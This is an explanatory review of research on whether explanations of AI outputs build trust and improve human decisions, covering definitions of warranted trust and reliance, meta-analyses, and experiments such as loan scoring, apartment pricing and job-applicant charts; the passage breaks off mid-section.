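# Whether explanations of AI behaviour build user trust, and what limits the people who receive them

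## What it means for an explanation to build trust

Explainable AI is a field of research that develops ways to give people information about why or how an AI system produced an output. This information is called an explanation, and the person who receives it is the explainee. The field grew quickly in the mid-2010s, when the most accurate AI systems were those that learn their own internal rules from data. Even the engineers who build such systems usually cannot read those rules. One reason researchers almost always gave for wanting explanations was that people will not use a system they do not trust, and will trust it once they understand it.

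In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, an explanation method that other researchers widely adopted. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, and argued that both depend directly on how well the person understands the model's behaviour.

One of their own experiments complicates the slogan that explanations build trust. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow instead. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world. After they saw the same photographs with the patches that had most influenced each answer,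 only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations may not account for the whole change, because the students had been trained to recognise this kind of flaw and were seeing the photographs for the second time. The fall in trust was still the right result, because the classifier was not trustworthy.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important, but it is missing from the aim given in slides by Gunning, the programme manager, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*: "understand, trust, and effectively manage". The same slides did, however, describe a future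 user who could say "I know when to trust you". Much research has since tested whether explanations increase trust, without testing whether that trust is appropriate. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

### A loan officer and a risk score

Suppose a bank's loan officer decides on applications with the help of an AI system that scores the risk of default. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses this case, which is ordinary enough to illustrate most of the definitions. If the system gives reasons along with the score, the officer is the explainee.

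Trust is the officer's willingness to depend on the score when they would lose something if it were wrong. This definition excludes an officer who has already settled on a decision, or who is scoring made-up applicants for a small fee, because neither has anything to lose from a wrong score. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments which simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. That is a problem for much of the evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used novices or crowd workers, often on tasks with little connection to the participants' expertise.

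Psychologists have defined trust in several ways. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still relies on, treats it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The review also quotes the most widely used definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party.

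Reliance is observable behaviour. A loan officer relies on a score if they follow it when approving or refusing a loan, whatever they privately think of it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means that the system can in fact be depended on for a given task. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to a "contract", which states something the system is supposed to do. The risk score might be reliable for salaried applicants but almost useless for the self-employed, or accurate on average but unfair to one group of applicants. We can therefore judge whether a system is trustworthy only after specifying what it is being trusted to do.

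Warranted trust is trust based on evidence that the system is trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues offer a causal test for it. If secretly making the risk model worse would lower the officer's trust, that trust is warranted. Trust that came from an attractive screen layout would not fall however bad the model became, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. The researchers suggest running this test as an experiment, measuring trust before and after making the model worse or better.

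The same test applies to explanations. An officer may trust a score because a fluent paragraph accompanies it. If the system would produce an equally fluent paragraph for a wrong score, the paragraph's fluency, like the screen layout, is no evidence that the score is right.

### What the officer may be looking at

One form of explanation, feature attribution, shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here, it might show that a missed payment raised the risk score a lot, a short time in the current job raised it a little, and a high income lowered it.

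LIME produces attributions of this kind. Applied to the loan case, it would make many altered copies of the application with some items blanked out, run each copy through the risk model, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the explanation that keeps the sum of two penalties as small as possible. In simplified notation, they look for

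$$\min_{g} \; \big[\, U_x(f, g) + C(g) \,\big]$$

where $f$ is the risk model, $x$ is the application, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family of simple models. The penalty $U_x$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the behaviour of $f$ for applications close to $x$, and $C$ measures how complicated $g$ is. A LIME explanation is therefore a compromise between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what actually determined the output, and being short enough to read. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between two text classifiers, they allowed six words per explanation. LIME is also a post-hoc method: a separate process produces the explanation after the model has already given its output.

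A counterfactual explanation shows the officer a change that would have altered the result. For instance, the applicant would have passed with an income 3,000 euros higher. An explanation by example compares the application with similar past ones, such as those of five borrowers, four of whom defaulted. The officer doesn't have to read a list of weights to use either kind, but neither gives a full account of the model.

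Language models can also explain their answers in prose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe a few kinds of explanation that users typically see. One is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show a summary of the trace instead of the raw text. Another is the post-hoc justification, which a model writes after the answer to argue for it. Palod and colleagues also tried a text that argues both for and against the answer. They cite evidence that a trace need not be faithful to how the model reached its conclusion, although it looks like a record of that process and is tempting to read as one.

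### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled, 60 used surveys or questionnaires. A common choice is the 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Researchers combine its items into a single score. Some researchers ask only one question, which is quick but, as *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out, usually less reliable than asking several.

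Measuring reliance requires observing what people do. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the person's final choice matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share in which the person changes an initial choice after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, the "weight of advice" measures how far a person moves towards the advice. A loan officer who first puts the default risk at 10%, sees the AI's score of 20% and settles on 15% has moved halfway.

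Researchers have often called all of these "trust". *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Lai and Tan measured trust as the percentage of AI predictions that people followed, and reported that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey, and reported that explanations left it unchanged. Because the two studies measured different things, their findings may not contradict each other.

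How much people use a system can differ from how much they trust it, for good reasons. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automated aid but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect use. Conversely, a loan officer with forty files to clear by the end of the day may follow a score they think poorly of.

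In recent studies, people's stated trust in AI only partly matches how much they rely on it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, describes students who distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but consulted them less. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but it is plausible.

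Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant over five rounds. In one version, nobody told the participants which answers were correct. They rated the assistant's deceptiveness differently depending on whether it had been accurate in the earlier rounds, but its accuracy made no clear difference to how often it persuaded them. In the last round, the assistant argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. It changed the participant's mind 48% of the time if it had always been wrong before and 38% of the time if it had always been right, a difference well within chance.

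Even a perfect measure of reliance does not show whether the person should have relied on the AI. Overreliance is following an AI output that is wrong, underreliance is rejecting one that is right, and appropriate reliance is following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis stress that agreement and switch fractions cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because neither accounts for whether the AI was correct.

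A more precise method asks the officer to decide, see the score, and decide again. Researchers can then count how often the officer abandons a wrong first decision for a correct score ("relative AI reliance") and how often the officer keeps a right first decision against a wrong score ("relative self-reliance"). Simpler counts also include cases where the AI agrees with an officer who would have made the right decision anyway, and those cases don't show whether the officer can spot a bad score.

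### A hundred answers

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. The risk system answers whether each of 100 applicants will repay or default, and 70 of its answers are right. Without explanations, the officer accepts 60 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer accepts 66 right answers and 26 wrong ones.

Anyone who measured only agreement would report a success, since acceptance has gone from 80 to 92. The false-trust rate gives a different picture. It is the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong, and Palod and colleagues define it as

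$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{answers accepted that are wrong}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 20/80, or 25%, without explanations and 26/92, or about 28%, with them. The number of correct judgments, which is right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, is 70 both without explanations (60 + 10) and with them (66 + 4). The last row of the table adds a different explanation that helps the officer notice errors.

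| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgments | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 25% |
| Explanation that persuades | 66 | 26 | 92 | 70 | 28% |
| Explanation that informs | 66 | 14 | 80 | 82 | 17.5% |

The persuasive explanation led the officer to accept six more correct answers and six more wrong ones. If following a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one, the officer is now worse off. An officer who accepted all 100 answers unread would also make 70 correct judgments, so the explanation has mostly moved this officer closer to blind acceptance. The informative explanation doesn't change the total number of answers the officer accepts, so a study that measured only whether trust increased would have recorded no effect.

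The false-trust rate has two weaknesses. A very cautious officer can bring it close to zero by accepting almost nothing, so it should be reported alongside the number of correct judgments. It also depends on how accurate the AI is. Accepting every answer gives a rate of 30% here, but would give 5% with a system that was right 95 times in 100. Still, the rate shows when people accept wrong answers, which a rise in overall acceptance can hide. An explanation that increases trust improves it only if it helps the person tell right answers from wrong ones.

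Four things limit how well the person can do that. First, the officer may understand only part of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could make sense of a prediction that depends on hundreds of features, even if they could see every weight. Second, the officer has limited time. The same researchers represent this limit as a budget, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at before judging a model. Third, the officer can't watch the system continuously, and Lee and See observe that people rely on trust instead of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Fourth, the officer already has beliefs about borrowers and computers. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) draw on cognitive psychology to argue that people fit explanations into the beliefs they already hold.

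## Pooled studies and surveys: the average effect of explanations

An experiment on explanations usually covers one system, one task and a few hundred people, and another team using a different task often gets a different result. A meta-analysis combines many such studies into a single estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In meta-analyses of trust and of the quality of people's decisions, the average effect of explanations is small.

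### Trust

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They kept 90 of the 1,305 records they found and calculated a pooled correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, runs from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes along with variation in explainability, which is just under 4%.

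Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results section. "Weak" is the better word, because moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they use.

The results of the 90 studies also differ from one another. I-squared, the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain, is 78%. The narrow confidence interval therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of the average but is a poor guide to any particular system. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread between studies implies that the true correlation in most settings is between zero and a little under 0.4.

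A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, and someone who already likes a system may rate its explanations as clearer. Other features of a system can also affect trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped create a platform showing their personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it did little to increase their trust. They trusted the platform mostly because researchers had built it rather than a company. If researchers also tend to explain their tools more fully than companies do, explainability and trust would be correlated across tools even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

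### The quality of decisions

Experiments can test cause better, because researchers randomly choose who sees an explanation. If they also know the right answers, they can count how often people decide correctly. Haag (2026) pooled such experiments from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. In every experiment, people chose between fixed answers, such as whether a review was positive or negative.

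People who had an AI system's answers with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (interval 0.28 to 0.76). But that difference includes the effect of the AI's answers. When Haag compared people who had answers and explanations with people who had only the answers, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16).

Haag uses standard deviations because the experiments had different tasks, some much harder than others. A standardised difference divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group:

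$$d = \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

One way to picture the result is to draw one person at random from each group and ask how often the person with explanations has the higher score. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between two such people has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, both measured in standard deviations of the original scores. The chance is therefore

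$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. With no effect at all, $P$ is 50%. For $d = 0.09$ it is about 52.5%.

The effect is also small when counted in correct answers. In one experiment where people judged 50 beer reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 5 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would then raise accuracy by roughly half a percentage point, or about one more correct judgment in every 200.

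Even this average may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag graded each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers points such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported only some of their results. The weaker studies reported larger benefits.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | Chance that a random person with explanations scores higher |
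|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 64% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, some concerns | 0.11 | 53% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 58% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | 52% |

Four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. Without them, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15 and the effect is no longer statistically significant. Explanations may still have some effect, but a large average benefit is unlikely, at least for the kinds of explanation and task that researchers have tested most.

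Haag compared three common kinds of explanation to see whether the studies had mixed good kinds with bad ones. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, so the same chart could help with one decision and hinder another. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

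Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had already found nearly the same average in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, but could use only nine articles. Explained AI had an advantage of 0.59 over no help and 0.07 over AI without explanations. With so little data, the interval around the 0.07 ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, as an explanation, while Haag grouped it with unexplained AI.

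Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new study would fall between −0.59 and 0.74 (the prediction interval). On that evidence, adding explanations to a new system could lead to a large improvement or substantial harm. The results in Haag's larger collection are more uniform. Five unusual results out of 68 produced most of the variation, and leaving them out barely changed the average.

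Both meta-analyses measured only accuracy, so they would not capture the benefit of an explanation that helped people decide faster or gave someone grounds for an appeal. Haag excluded experiments in which the explanation came after the task to help people learn for the next one. The time and effort it takes to check whether an output is right is one likely reason for the small averages, but few studies reported enough to test such causes. The pooled studies also barely cover explanations written by language models, which are now the kind most people see.

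### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero can hide the pattern in the loan officer's hundred answers, where the persuasive explanation helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. The same thing happened in the beer-review experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The tasks for crowd workers were judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some people also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words produced with LIME, and for the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

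On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. The explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. Highlights a researcher picked by hand were no better than LIME's.

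Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The drop in accuracy was clearest on the beer reviews and the logic questions. People became more willing to accept the AI's advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

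How large a loss the average can hide depends on how accurate the AI is. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $g$ the gain in people's accuracy on those cases, and $l$ the loss on the others. The overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of just over five points on the cases it gets wrong. The more accurate the AI, the larger the loss that the same gain offsets. A reader who sees only the average would miss that loss, even though the AI's errors are the cases where human review is supposed to help.

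As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues also tested an "adaptive" version that highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. The researchers suggest this was because people still had to catch the errors the AI made with high confidence, which is difficult and slow. The experiment is several years old and used an early language model, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

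A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in a task closer to office work. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how the applicant's experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English counted towards the score.

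Participants should have been able to spot the bad scores by comparing the charts with the CVs. The researchers had biased the bars downwards along with the scores, so a chart might show an applicant's English lowering their score even though their CV listed them as fluent.

Participants noticed many of the errors. Their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, and from the accurate ones by 15. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. A biased chart repeats the error in the score, but it can look like independent evidence that the score is right. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores. People who saw the charts also rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for those who didn't.

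The charts had almost no relation to participants' reported trust, but they changed what participants did. A researcher who used only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations were harmless.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would help people notice errors, but they found the opposite effect on ratings in an exploratory analysis. The result wasn't a complete surprise, because their preregistration, the plan they filed in advance, had mentioned that explanations might merely convince people. They collected the data in 2022 and tested only one kind of chart and one large, consistent error. About 40% of participants said they had experience as recruiters, and the result held when the researchers accounted for this.

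If explanations can make people too ready to accept an AI's errors, one remedy is to tell them in advance where the system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, a sample meant to represent the adult population. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with the AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction most.

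Each participant received one of five introductions to the system. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's score. The researchers then compared participants' trust with the AI's accuracy on the cases each participant saw.

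The warning affected only the ratings people gave case by case, and only in comparison with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on answers to a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples were flattering or unflattering didn't matter either. People's trust didn't come to match the AI's accuracy better over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because the researchers didn't tell them the correct diagnoses.

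Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Their strongest evidence is that the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far case-by-case trust departed from the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of this gap arises because some sets contained more AI errors than others, so the distance between trust and accuracy would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The gap was much smaller in the raw trust ratings, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. The experiment gives weak support for warnings and somewhat stronger support for measuring trust case by case. It doesn't show what effect the explanations had, since every participant received them.

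### What the public says it wants

Even if explanations seldom improve decisions, people may want them for other reasons. Researchers have surveyed people about this, sometimes making them choose between a system that explains its decisions and one that is more accurate. The forced choice shows which matters more to people, though the two don't always conflict in practice.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. When asked only how important it was that an AI's decisions be explainable, most people said it was important. The average answer in nationally representative samples from both countries was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. People cared most about uses such as deciding on parole and least about sorting photographs. They also cared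 more when the stakes were high or when the AI was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines.

When explanation came at the expense of accuracy, similar respondents leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, which was also when they most wanted explanations. The overall preference was mild, about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral. That is surprising, because one end of the scale stood for an AI that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate", which would be useless for almost any purpose. Many respondents evidently wanted some of both. Nussberger and colleagues also warn that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

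*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that had five days to consider the kind of questions survey respondents answer in minutes. The juries, each with 18 members of the public, met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. They heard from expert witnesses, discussed the evidence and then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

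| Situation | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For strokes and kidney transplants, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system even though it gave no explanations. One juror said of the transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, only 25% and 22% chose it. The jurors' reasons suggest that the difference depends on what someone could do with the explanation. A rejected applicant might learn how to do better next time, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. High stakes can't account for the difference, since a wrong decision in criminal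 justice can also ruin a life.

Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the two juries differed. In the recruitment case, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. The scenarios also fixed how much each explanation would reduce accuracy, and a smaller reduction might have changed many votes.

Patients may see medical AI differently from the jurors. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. They generally favoured AI in health care, but preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead the decisions. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available, so the sample doesn't represent patients worldwide. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue from the juries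 that people don't care about explanations in medicine.

These surveys record what people expect from explanations, and those expectations can be wrong. The jurors valued explanations partly because they thought explanations would help humans find and correct biases in a system. The job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues came close to testing this, and the charts had the opposite effect.

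## Experiments on whether people understand explanations

People must understand an explanation before it can help them find a fault in a system. Many studies check this only by asking them, which is the easiest method, but people can be wrong about what they understand. In the experiment with job applicants, participants who saw the charts rated their own understanding higher but stayed closer to the faulty scores.

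A stricter test gives people a task. A researcher might show a loan officer a new application and ask what risk score the model will give it. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs. In a counterfactual version, the researcher alters an application the officer has already seen, perhaps by removing a missed payment, and asks for the new score. Other tests measure whether the officer catches the model's mistakes, or how well they choose which applications to leave to the model. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

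### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the US. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model, which was a simple formula. The short version used only the number of bathrooms $b$ and the floor area $s$ in square feet:

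$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,s - 260{,}000$$

A longer version added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers randomly chose which version each participant got and whether they saw the numbers in the formula or only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two versions almost always gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

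In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what price the model would give, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden. They would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's prices.

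The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives a price of $1,516,000 for it, but would give $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Seeing that each bathroom adds $350,000 is enough to spot the problem, yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model overpriced it by $541,000. Showing the formula made no clear difference to how closely people followed that price, but people with no model estimated the apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

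| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's price, and half saw a warning about odd apartments | People corrected it less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

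Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the formula's numbers fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The third experiment fits this explanation because participants had already looked at each apartment by itself, and the fourth fits because a red message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Another possible explanation is that people who could predict the model well had just written down a price that was too high, and stuck near it. This can't fully explain the harm, which reappeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's price.

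The evidence for overload is still indirect. The fourth experiment also included a three-bathroom apartment of only 350 square feet, and for that apartment the warning may have reduced the harm without removing it. All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model.

The result is striking because the formula was a short and perfectly faithful explanation. It was useful to the researchers, who had read it to work out which apartments the model would misprice. But they knew they were looking for errors and had time to look, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments.

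### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store in which people keep and combine information while they think. The apartment experiments suggest how quickly an explanation can fill it. Participants who saw the full eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's price. They did worse even than people who saw no formula, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this last comparison only after seeing the data. Applying the formula means multiplying eight pairs of numbers and keeping a running total.

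In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules and varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each, how often terms recurred, and whether the rules introduced new concepts. For instance, one rule in a loan system might define a "stretched borrower" and a later rule might use that label, so the reader has to remember what it means. People took longer over more complex rule sets and found them harder, and new concepts slowed them the most. The effect of complexity on accuracy was much less clear.

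People with enough time can partly make up for limited memory by going slowly. A loan officer with forty files may not have time to work through a long explanation, or may be able to but unwilling to make the effort. Shortening the explanation helps with memory, but a short explanation may seem complete while leaving out the part of the model that matters.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named this the illusion of explanatory depth. As Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them work,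 answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how mechanisms work lower after trying to explain them. They overrated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible cause is that people mistake being able to name a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves.

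*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Ratings may therefore fall partly because trying to explain something makes people doubt their understanding in general, and not only because they find a gap in their knowledge of zippers.

There is little evidence that limited working memory causes the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of events in their country's history. While doing so, some had to remember dot patterns and syllables under time pressure, and others had a lighter task. The heavier load had no direct effect on how much the 255 students included in the analysis overrated their understanding. Students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated it more, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

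Feature attributions seem likely to produce the illusion, because they list the factors in a decision without showing how those factors interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with 40 people guided by a moderator over a video call and 107 who took part online alone. Participants played private lenders looking at a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk of default. Values that raised the estimate were in red cells, and values that lowered it were in blue cells. Participants could load other requests, or invent an applicant and see the estimated risk.

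Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
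| After eight questions about what it would predict | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would give an average of $6/5 + 2/3 \approx 1.9$ correct answers. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the moderated ones 2.85, so they had learned something about the model, but not much.

The online participants remained confident for longer. The moderated group lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had, but the online group barely changed theirs until they saw the results. The online group had also spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, while the moderated group had spent almost ten. Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and some of them called the AI illogical when a pattern didn't match what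 they expected of borrowers.

The experiment is good evidence that people overrate what they have learned from attributions, but weaker evidence against the attributions themselves. Everyone who took the test had seen the attributions, so the experiment can't show whether they improved people's predictions. A poor mark would also make most people think less of their understanding, whatever they had been studying.

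People trained in machine learning can still misread interpretability tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using these tools and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Chromik and colleagues note that Kaur's participants took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model, which is what data scientists mainly want such tools for.

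### Knowing when to hand over a task

The most encouraging experiments instead tested whether an explanation of the AI can help people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents chose, for each of four apartments, whether to predict the listing price themselves or hand the task to an AI, without seeing the AI's price. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the real listing price. Before they began, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's prices in general.

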